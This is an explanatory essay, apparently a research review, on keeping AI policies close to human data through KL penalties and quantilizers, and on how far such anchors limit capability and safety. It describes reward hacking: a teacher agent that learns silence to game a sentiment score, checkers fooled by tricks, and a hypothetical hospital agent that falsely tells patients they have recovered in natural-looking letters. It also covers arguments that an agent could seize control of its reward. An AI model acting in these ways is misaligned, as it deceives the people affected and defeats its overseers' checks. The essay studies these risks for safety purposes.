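# Where AI capability gains come from when policies stay close to human data

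## What does it mean for a policy to stay close to human data?

Large language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. One family of AI safety proposals would build on this by keeping an AI's behaviour statistically close to human behaviour, so that it should seldom do the disastrous things that people seldom do. An anchor is anything that keeps an AI's behaviour close to that of people or of a model of them. But an AI that acts much like people may not achieve much more than they do. How much an anchor limits an AI depends on where the AI's abilities come from. Some are in the trained model, while others come from the search, tools, memory and training data around it, which an anchor on the model may not restrict.

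### How a language model becomes a policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account of how developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, a neural network processes a huge number of examples from across the internet, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when the network predicts wrongly. The result is a base model, which continues a text roughly as human texts tend to continue. Post-training then makes the base model suitable for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is more training in prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from an automatic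 check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything that came before. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the action might be a chess move or the turn of a steering wheel. For a language model, the action is a token, usually a word or a piece of one, and the policy assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A command to delete a file is also a string of tokens, so the same policy covers the essays a model writes and the commands it runs.

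### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far one policy lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so small differences add up over a long answer.

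Suppose an assistant is about to overwrite a file and can either ask first or go ahead. The old policy asks 99% of the time and the new one asks 50% of the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. It is this large because going ahead without asking, which was rare under the old policy, is now fifty times as likely. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.64 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance.

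The asymmetry matters most when one of the probabilities is zero. Suppose a careful person never overwrites a file without asking, and a model of that person gives the act a 1% chance. Then KL(person‖model) is about 0.01 nats, which suggests excellent imitation, but KL(model‖person) is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a similar case in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* to warn that a policy can be very close to a good model of a trusted human and still be arbitrarily far from the human.

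### Four senses of "close to human data"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different conditions, and a policy can meet one of them while failing the rest.

The simplest sense is imitation, where the policy is close because developers trained it to predict what people do. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, shows that the ordinary loss for this kind of training equals KL(data‖model) plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. This direction of the divergence penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something in the data, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things that nobody in the data ever did. Imitation describes how a policy was trained in the past, and later training can move the policy anywhere.

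A KL penalty acts during that later training. Developers freeze a copy of the model, most often the version that has already learned to follow instructions, and use it as the reference model. The quantity that training then maximises is

reward − λ · KL(policy‖reference model),

where λ sets the price of drift. In practice the training software samples an answer from the policy, looks up the probability that each of the two models gives to each token, and adds up the differences in log-probability. At λ = 0.05, an answer worth one point of reward loses half its value if the policy has drifted ten nats to produce it. The order inside the brackets is now the reverse of the order in imitation, so the charge falls on the policy for favouring what the reference model rates as unlikely. It is still only a charge, though, and a large enough reward can cover it. When Cohen and colleagues tried a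 fixed penalty in their own experiments, it stopped mattering once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and they replaced it with a hard cap on total divergence.

A stricter condition limits the policy to actions that a human might plausibly take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized this idea as the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, weighted by how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, such as a tenth or a hundredth. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human, and an action that no human would take keeps a probability of zero. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*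 that the method is pure imitation at q = 1 and approaches choosing the best action in the human repertoire as q approaches zero.

Nobody has the true human distribution, only a model of it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a cautious imitator that considers several hypotheses about the human. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. They summarize the ordinary penalty as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and the cautious version as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". So far the cautious imitator exists only in theory, because no one knows how to compute it at scale.

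Finally, a policy can be close to its starting point because training did not move it far. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose work Lambert's chapter reports, found that many different policies can solve a new task and that reinforcement learning tends to land on one near the original in KL divergence. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens behavior it already showed some of the time. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows a run of about a million attempts with the KL penalty set to zero, in which the divergence from the reference model rose for a while and then fluctuated. Researchers have observed this tendency to stay close, but nothing enforces it, and a different reward or a longer run could move the policy further.

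*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models, asks for a "strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior". Its aim resembles that of an anchor, but this written guidance doesn't measure or cap a model's distance from human behaviour. Whether a model follows it depends on how well the training worked.

### Why anyone wants an anchor

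The case for anchoring begins with how hard it is to write down a goal. Carey collects examples of optimisers given slightly wrong goals. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highest by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew long legs and fell over. These failures are harmless, but the same gap between the goal and the intention could matter a great deal in a more capable system. MIRI gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, with no term in its goal for avoiding a crash. Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that a sufficiently capable learner would have an incentive to take control of its own reward and stop people from interfering.

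Keeping a policy close to human data is meant to make harmful actions rare, because people in the same position rarely take them. Suppose a human trader would take some market-wrecking action once in a million decisions. A perfect imitator takes it equally rarely. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth takes it at most once in 100,000 decisions, and one that picks from the top hundredth at most once in 10,000. Taylor proved more generally that the expected harm from these two quantilizers is at most 10 and 100 times, respectively, the expected harm from drawing from the human distribution. An unrestricted maximiser has no such limit and takes the action every time if it scores highest.

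The argument holds only if human behaviour is safe in the respect that matters and the AI's circumstances resemble ones that people have faced. The rate it gives is also per decision, so in a system that makes millions of decisions a day, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would happen many times a day. MIRI notes the related problem that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

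Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car had to get over a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with a known trick for trapping the ball and running up the score. In all three, the agents that maximised the flawed reward scored well on it but badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers beat them on the real objective. The quantilizer that kept the top hundredth also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These are toy problems with five runs each, but they are stronger evidence that an anchor protects against a bad reward than that it leaves much room for improvement.

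The main objection, made in the essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the human-trained model beneath it to the extent that it is more powerful. Risk does seem to rise with power, since the same selection that makes good actions more likely can make bad ones more likely too. But this doesn't establish how much risk comes with a given gain in usefulness. A tenfold rise in a very small risk may be worth accepting for a large gain, and how much gain is possible at a given distance from human data is a mathematical question. Cohen and colleagues claim a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but say they have none to the best performance possible.

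### The policy and the system around it

So far the anchor applies to a policy, but people nearly always use a system, which is the policy together with everything that surrounds it when it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with web access, content filters and a chat interface.

A simple agent that repairs faults in a payroll program might have four parts: a language model, a code interpreter, a notes file and a checker. The model reads the fault report and writes a change to the program. The interpreter runs the changed program and returns the output, which becomes part of the model's next input. If the change fails, the model records what it tried in the notes file, so that the next attempt can start from there. After eight attempts, the checker runs a set of tests on each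 result and keeps one that passes.

The policy here is only the language model. Its probabilities for a given text are the same on the eighth attempt as on the first. The agent can still do things that the model alone cannot, because the interpreter does exact arithmetic and the notes file keeps facts that the model would otherwise lose. If each attempt succeeds one time in five, independently of the others, and the checker never errs, the agent delivers a working repair within eight attempts about 83% of the time, with no change to the model. An anchor that compares the model's token probabilities with a reference model's would not detect any of that gain.

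This suggests that if developers keep the policy close to human data, capability gains will move to the other parts of the system. One might call this the shift hypothesis. Better search, tools and memory could raise performance without changing the policy. Synthetic data (training data that models write) and tasks that the system sets for itself are a harder case because they improve the system by retraining the policy, so keeping the policy close to human data may limit those gains. The hypothesis could also fail if the other parts only help when the policy improves as well. An interpreter is of little use to a model that cannot write code, and a checker that picks among eight bad attempts returns a bad attempt. In that case, limiting the policy would limit the whole system. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much capability can improve without changes to the policy.

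The premise that policies stay close to human data may not hold for every model. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty, but by 2026 Lambert was listing prominent recipes without one, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Such models began with imitation and may have drifted only a little since, but no explicit penalty keeps them near a reference model. Their progress is therefore only indirect evidence of what developers could achieve with the penalty.

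## How much can a policy improve within a fixed distance of human behaviour?

A policy that stays close to human data can still get much better at things its reference model already does some of the time, but it can improve very little at things the reference model almost never does. Both results follow from finding the policy that scores best when the objective penalises drift from the reference model.

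### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a penalty maximises reward − λ · KL(policy‖reference model). For any one prompt, a single policy achieves the maximum:

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z

Here y is a whole response, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ · ( ln p\*(y) − ln p_ref(y) + ln Z ). Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy p,

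E_p[r] − λ · KL(p‖p_ref) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(p‖p\*),

where E_p[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from p. The term λ · ln Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best choice therefore makes the last term zero, which happens only when p is p\* itself.

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's trajectory, which is its full sequence of actions and observations. If the agent's environment is partly random, the formula becomes an upper limit, because reaching it would also require making lucky events more likely.

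Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and λ is 0.05. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^20, or about 485 million. If the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts, the best policy is right almost every time. If the reference model is right once in a trillion attempts, the best policy is right about once in 2,000. If the reference model gives correct answers zero probability, so does the best policy, however small λ is.

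Language models give nearly every token a nonzero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A training run that learns from sampled attempts cannot reward a response it never samples.

Gaps in the human data can also make the penalty harmful. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to walk and to handle objects, with a penalty for departing from a neural network that imitated experts. The network became most confident in situations the experts had never visited. In those situations, the penalty became very large and pulled the robots towards poor actions, which made learning slow and unstable. Using a reference model whose uncertainty increased with distance from the demonstrations fixed the problem.

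The formula also assumes that the reference model stays fixed, but some recent methods change it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, keep a KL term but update the reference model during training. If each round starts from the previous round's best policy, the reweightings multiply, and ten rounds at λ = 0.5 end at the same policy as one round at λ = 0.05. Each round moves the policy only modestly, but its distance from the original human-trained model keeps growing. Recipes with no KL penalty, like those Lambert lists from 2026, set no limit on that distance. Whatever the method, the distance a policy has moved still limits how much reward it can have gained.

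### Reliability is cheap and missing skill is expensive

If the reference model succeeds with probability s, the closest policy that always succeeds drops the failed responses and keeps the successful ones in their old proportions. Each remaining response becomes 1/s times as likely, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/s). Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 100% therefore requires a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, while raising it to 50% requires only about 2.8 nats.

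Whether 6.9 nats is a large divergence depends on the length of the task. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the divergence for a whole trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

An agent's trajectory also contains things the policy didn't write, such as the output of a program. Given the same history, these are equally likely under both policies, so they add nothing to the sum. Over 10,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages about 0.0007 nats per token, which would be very hard to notice in a sample of the text. But most of the change could fall on one early decision, such as which method to try.

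The same arithmetic makes a per-token limit weak on long tasks. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, enough to guarantee an outcome that the reference model would produce less than once in 10^43 attempts. Anyone proposing an anchor has to specify whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole trajectory.

Now consider a task with 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and suppose that success at each step is independent of the others.

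| Reference model's success rate per step | Its chance of completing the task | Cost of certain success |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 nat |
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | 10 nats |
| 90% | about 1 in 10^46 | 105 nats |
| 50% | about 1 in 10^301 | 693 nats |
| 10% | 1 in 10^1000 | 2,303 nats |

A policy can become much more reliable at steps the reference model usually gets right without moving far from that model, but learning steps the model usually gets wrong requires moving much further. For example, a reference model that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never finish a task of about 1,000 steps, yet a policy that always finishes is only ten nats away from it. If the reference model gets each step right 10% of the time, the distance is about 230 times as large.

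The distance required depends heavily on whether steps succeed independently. Suppose a reference model has learned from experts, who get every step right, and novices, who get every step wrong. It works like an expert for the whole task one time in ten, and like a novice otherwise. Its average success rate per step is 10%, but a policy that always works like the expert is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the reference model over the entire task. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model lacks a skill, or only that it seldom uses a skill it has, and the second problem can be fixed while staying much closer to the reference model.

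Many rewards are graded rather than pass or fail. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference model can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). This limit is two standard deviations at two nats and four standard deviations at eight nats.

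*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for rewards of any shape, the best policy gains exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences between it and the reference model in both directions. For a given reward, this maximum gain depends on the reference model, and the paper shows how developers can estimate it from that model's own samples before any training. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ needed more.

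### Selecting among human-like attempts

Best-of-n sampling gets its gains without any training. A system draws n attempts from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but the answers that emerge follow a new distribution, which satisfies

KL(best-of-n‖reference model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had commonly treated it as the exact value. The proof assumes that the model has a finite number of possible responses and that no two earn the same reward. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so unlikely that n draws will hardly ever contain a repeat, but loose when the best response is already common. For example, if the only responses are heads and tails,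 equally likely, and heads is better, increasing n makes heads almost certain. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

The bound is 1.2 nats for eight attempts, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. The payroll agent described earlier, whose perfect checker raised success from 20% to 83% over eight attempts, moved its output by about 0.92 nats if it picked at random among the repairs that passed. Selection like this causes little divergence but takes a lot of computing, since each extra nat requires nearly three times as many attempts.

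Trained policies tend to improve less than best-of-n does for the same divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with three common training methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every distance, although at the largest distance it needed nearly 10,000 attempts per prompt. All three training methods fell well short of that limit. The models were small, with one and seven billion parameters, but the result suggests that the limit overstates what current training methods achieve.

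Quantilizers can also be measured by their KL divergence from human behaviour. Each human-like action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for the top tenth and 6.9 for the top thousandth. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any event can become, while a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average. For example, a policy can raise the probability of an act from one in a million to one in a hundred with a divergence of just 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make that act at most 9% more likely.

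That stricter limit gives a guarantee about harms the score doesn't measure. Carey restates Taylor's result that if human actions carry an average hidden loss of k, and hidden effects are never better than neutral, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured score minus k/q. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth therefore raises this guaranteed minimum only if the measured score rises by more than 90k. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method beats plain imitation only where some fairly common actions are much better than average. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation keeps any guarantee.

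Long tasks weaken the limit here too. A quantilizer that picks from the better half of actions at each of 1,000 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 2^1000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs at different steps are independent.

### How imitators can beat their teachers

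The calculations so far take the reference model's success rate as given. But a model trained on the behaviour of many people can be better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, on the text of human games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. They gave the models no board or list of rules. To rate each model, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

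In Zhang and colleagues' theory, exact imitation can't produce a gain. A perfect imitator plays each move like a player drawn at random from the group, so on average it does no better than the group's best player. The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. At very low temperature, the model nearly always plays the move that the group as a whole favours most. Weak players' blunders differ from one another's, so this amounts to a majority vote that filters out many blunders.

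At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but the model capped at 1,500 did not beat its teachers. For the weakest model, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, though by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1,500 model failed because its data was less varied. A player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same does not hold between 1,500 and 2,000. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves did become less varied as the cap rose. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the evidence covers only three caps, all in chess.

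Lowering the temperature also moves the policy away from the human data. If half of the players would choose the most likely move in every position, a policy that always plays it diverges from the human data by 0.69 nats per move, or about 26 nats over a game of 38 moves. The policy is then far from human behaviour over the whole game, even though it stays close at each step.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes this averaging from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. Averaging works only if the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, so it would not remove a mistake that most of them share. A model can also draw on different specialists for different questions, as long as they mostly write within their own fields, or learn to combine what different experts know. The framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results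 are not evidence of solutions beyond those of a human expert. Imitation can raise the starting point somewhat, but these experiments don't show that it can supply skills none of the teachers had.

### When the reward is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reward measures what people want. Often it is only a proxy, and optimising it can then make the policy worse, even within the KL limit.

The classic experiment dates from the period of GPT-3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model of six billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policies drifted, their scores from the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve had the form

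true score = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The score peaks at d = α/2β, and on this curve a policy with four times the divergence of the peak scores the same as the initial policy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better true scores. A KL penalty slowed the drift, much like stopping the training early, but did not improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

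*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall in a small numerical example. The proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs. As selection grows stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. Staying close to the reference model gives little protection when the proxy overrates an output that model already produces often. With a second proxy that does this, even a policy with a bounded budget can end with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

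More recent tests support the basic pattern. Aouad and colleagues used a judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. The best true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theoretical bound, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by less than 40%. The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and exceeding it risks making the policy worse. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, policies over-optimised a proxy trained only on numerical scores, even after the researchers updated it. A proxy that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was much less prone to over-optimisation.

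These policies went wrong as they moved further away, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can also go wrong while hardly moving. This can happen when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t², so that an error above a million occurs once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 raises its average reward by at least ten points. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, and the other 99,999 responses are no better than before. By going further out into the tail, a policy can make the proxy reward arbitrarily large while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

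If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the result reverses, and loosening the penalty raises quality without limit as long as quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would fool one of the models. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore remains mainly a theoretical risk for reward models like these, but Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

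*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare events more heavily. For a broad class of reward tails, this prevents unlimited reward inflation at a fixed divergence. A quantilizer applies the strictest version of this idea by capping every increase in probability.

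Another remedy is to bound the reward, as pass/fail checkers do. Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation, and gives this as a reason why the KL penalty now plays a smaller role. But a checker can still be fooled. The best policy multiplies the weight of every passing answer by the same factor, so honest solutions and tricks keep the odds they had in the reference model. If one attempt in a million fools the checker and one in ten solves the task honestly, honest solutions outnumber tricks by 100,000 to one, whatever the value of λ. If only one in a billion solves it honestly, tricks outnumber honest solutions by a thousand to one. The KL penalty therefore gives the least protection on tasks that people can hardly ever do, which is where a superhuman policy would be most useful.

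## Does staying close to a model of humans keep behaviour human?

Staying close to a model of humans doesn't necessarily keep behaviour human. Developers can limit a policy's distance from a model of people, but they can't measure its distance from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent could stay fairly close to an ideal model of humans while doing things that none of those humans would do. They also trained a language model that seems to have done this on a small scale.

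### The gap between people and their imitator

The trusted policy is how people really behave, the reference model imitates them, and reinforcement learning produces the agent's policy. Training the imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. KL(agent‖people) can still be large, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that rule guarantees that two towns within five miles of a third are within ten miles of each other.

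Cohen and colleagues show this with coins, in an example similar to the overwritten file. The person's coin always lands tails, the imitator's occasionally lands heads, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent is then zero nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person. A more accurate imitator doesn't reduce that distance unless its coin can never land heads.

Merely copying such rare errors might do little harm. The more serious worry is that an agent will seek them out because they increase its reward.

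### Why simple behaviour is cheap in a new situation

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It predicts the human's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might be generating those actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and the weights then shift towards programs that predict the human well.

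Suppose an imitator has watched a clerk process invoices for years. One program that fits the record is "check every invoice". Another is "check every invoice until the office first changes currency, then approve everything". The two programs make identical predictions until the currency changes, so observations from before then can't distinguish them. The imitator considers the second program less likely only because it is longer. When the change comes, the imitator still gives some probability to approving everything, even if the clerk would never do it.

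The proof applies this trick to the agent's own goal. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction: once an event E has happened for the first time, search for a policy that scores above v on the goal U, and follow it. The target v can be any score below the best achievable. The instruction adds at most

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, d is a small constant for the search code, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The last term is there to make the search computable.

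Every program therefore has a modified twin with at least 2^−Δ times its weight. Before E, each twin makes the same predictions as the original, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights. After E, all the twins follow the high-scoring policy, so the imitator must give any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that policy gives it. This means the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

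This is the total divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's lifetime, because switching adds to it only once. If Δ were 100 bits, the total would be about 69 nats, which a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow after 7,000 tokens. Before E, the agent can copy the imitator exactly, which adds no divergence and leaves the entire allowance for later.

The bound depends on how briefly one can describe the event and the goal, and it has no term for how well the humans behave. "Add up the rewards" is a very short description. The resulting actions could be intricate, such as taking control of the machine that issues the rewards, but the policy still counts as simple because it can be described briefly.

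Other measures of distance don't remove the problem. In the proof, no sequence of actions becomes more than 2^Δ times as likely, so the high-scoring policy would also satisfy a quantilizer's cap of 2^Δ or looser. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it went, is worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect.

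### Why more data barely helps

The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, although more data usually makes an imitator more accurate. The amount matters only because a longer history leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest in your last month.

Their Proposition 2 shows how slowly this helps. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. This is because reaching step number T is itself an event that has never happened before, and some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions. There is therefore always a simple unprecedented event still to come.

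However, the proof doesn't limit how long an unprecedented situation takes to arise, and it could take longer than any real system's lifetime. The paper's example of self-driving cars is better practical evidence, because they keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent with new tools may meet unfamiliar situations even more often.

### What the theorem assumes

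The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from earlier theoretical work, and it is plausible for an agent that could seize control of its own reward, but much less plausible for one whose reward comes from a sealed mathematics checker. The agent must also be capable enough to find the high-scoring policy, and its lifetime KL budget must be large enough to allow it. A sufficiently tight budget would still rule out that policy, but it would also block useful changes that require as much KL divergence.

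The least realistic assumption is that the imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run and which never quite rules out any program that fits the data. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. But robot experiments by Rudner and colleagues suggest otherwise, since unfamiliar situations tightened the penalty instead of loosening it. Experiments would have to test whether language models avoid ruling out possibilities in the way the theorem requires.

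### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

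The base version of Mixtral was also the reference model. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which the researchers phased in gradually from zero during the first half of training. They ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of that budget to steer the conversation towards silence, with moderate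 success.

In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Doubling the conversation length with the same total budget halved the allowance per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The earlier warning about per-token limits on long tasks therefore also applies to a real model.

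The agent may have been further from people than from Mixtral, the reference model. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference model does in only one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count how often this happens, and text scraped from the web may include plenty of broken transcripts with empty turns.

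The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple, unlikely behaviour in an imitator and make it dominant within a modest budget. It does not test whether near-maximal reward is simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is easy to describe whether or not it is rewarded. The harm was limited to a teacher being rude, so the experiment is evidence for the mechanism but not for catastrophe.

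### Human sentences, inhuman plans

A related argument is that a KL penalty mostly constrains a model's sentences and barely constrains its plans. The penalty stops the model from drifting into gibberish, but the model can still write fluent, natural prose while carrying out a plan that no human would choose.

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's waiting list and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for shortening it. Booking extra clinics would earn 0.4, and telling every patient that they have recovered would earn 1. If the reference model would choose the second plan once in 10,000 attempts, choosing it every time adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. After that choice, the reference model would write much the same courteous letters as the agent, so the remaining text adds almost nothing. Over 5,000 tokens, the average is about 0.002 nats per token, and someone checking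 the letters one sentence at a time would find nothing odd about the style.

So the argument is right about how the text would look, but wrong that the plan incurs no penalty. The less likely the reference model is to follow a plan, the larger the penalty. If the reference model chose the false letters once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy under the penalty at λ = 0.05 would choose them about 94% of the time. If the reference model chose them only once in a trillion attempts, the best policy would do so about once in six million. The penalty is therefore far too small if hospital managers would do this less than once in a trillion times but the model imitating them puts it at one in 10,000. The theorem relies on the same gap between the model's odds and those of real people.

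There is good evidence that a few ordinary-looking choices can decide how a long text turns out. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve competition mathematics. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions in a version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in a more tightly constrained version.

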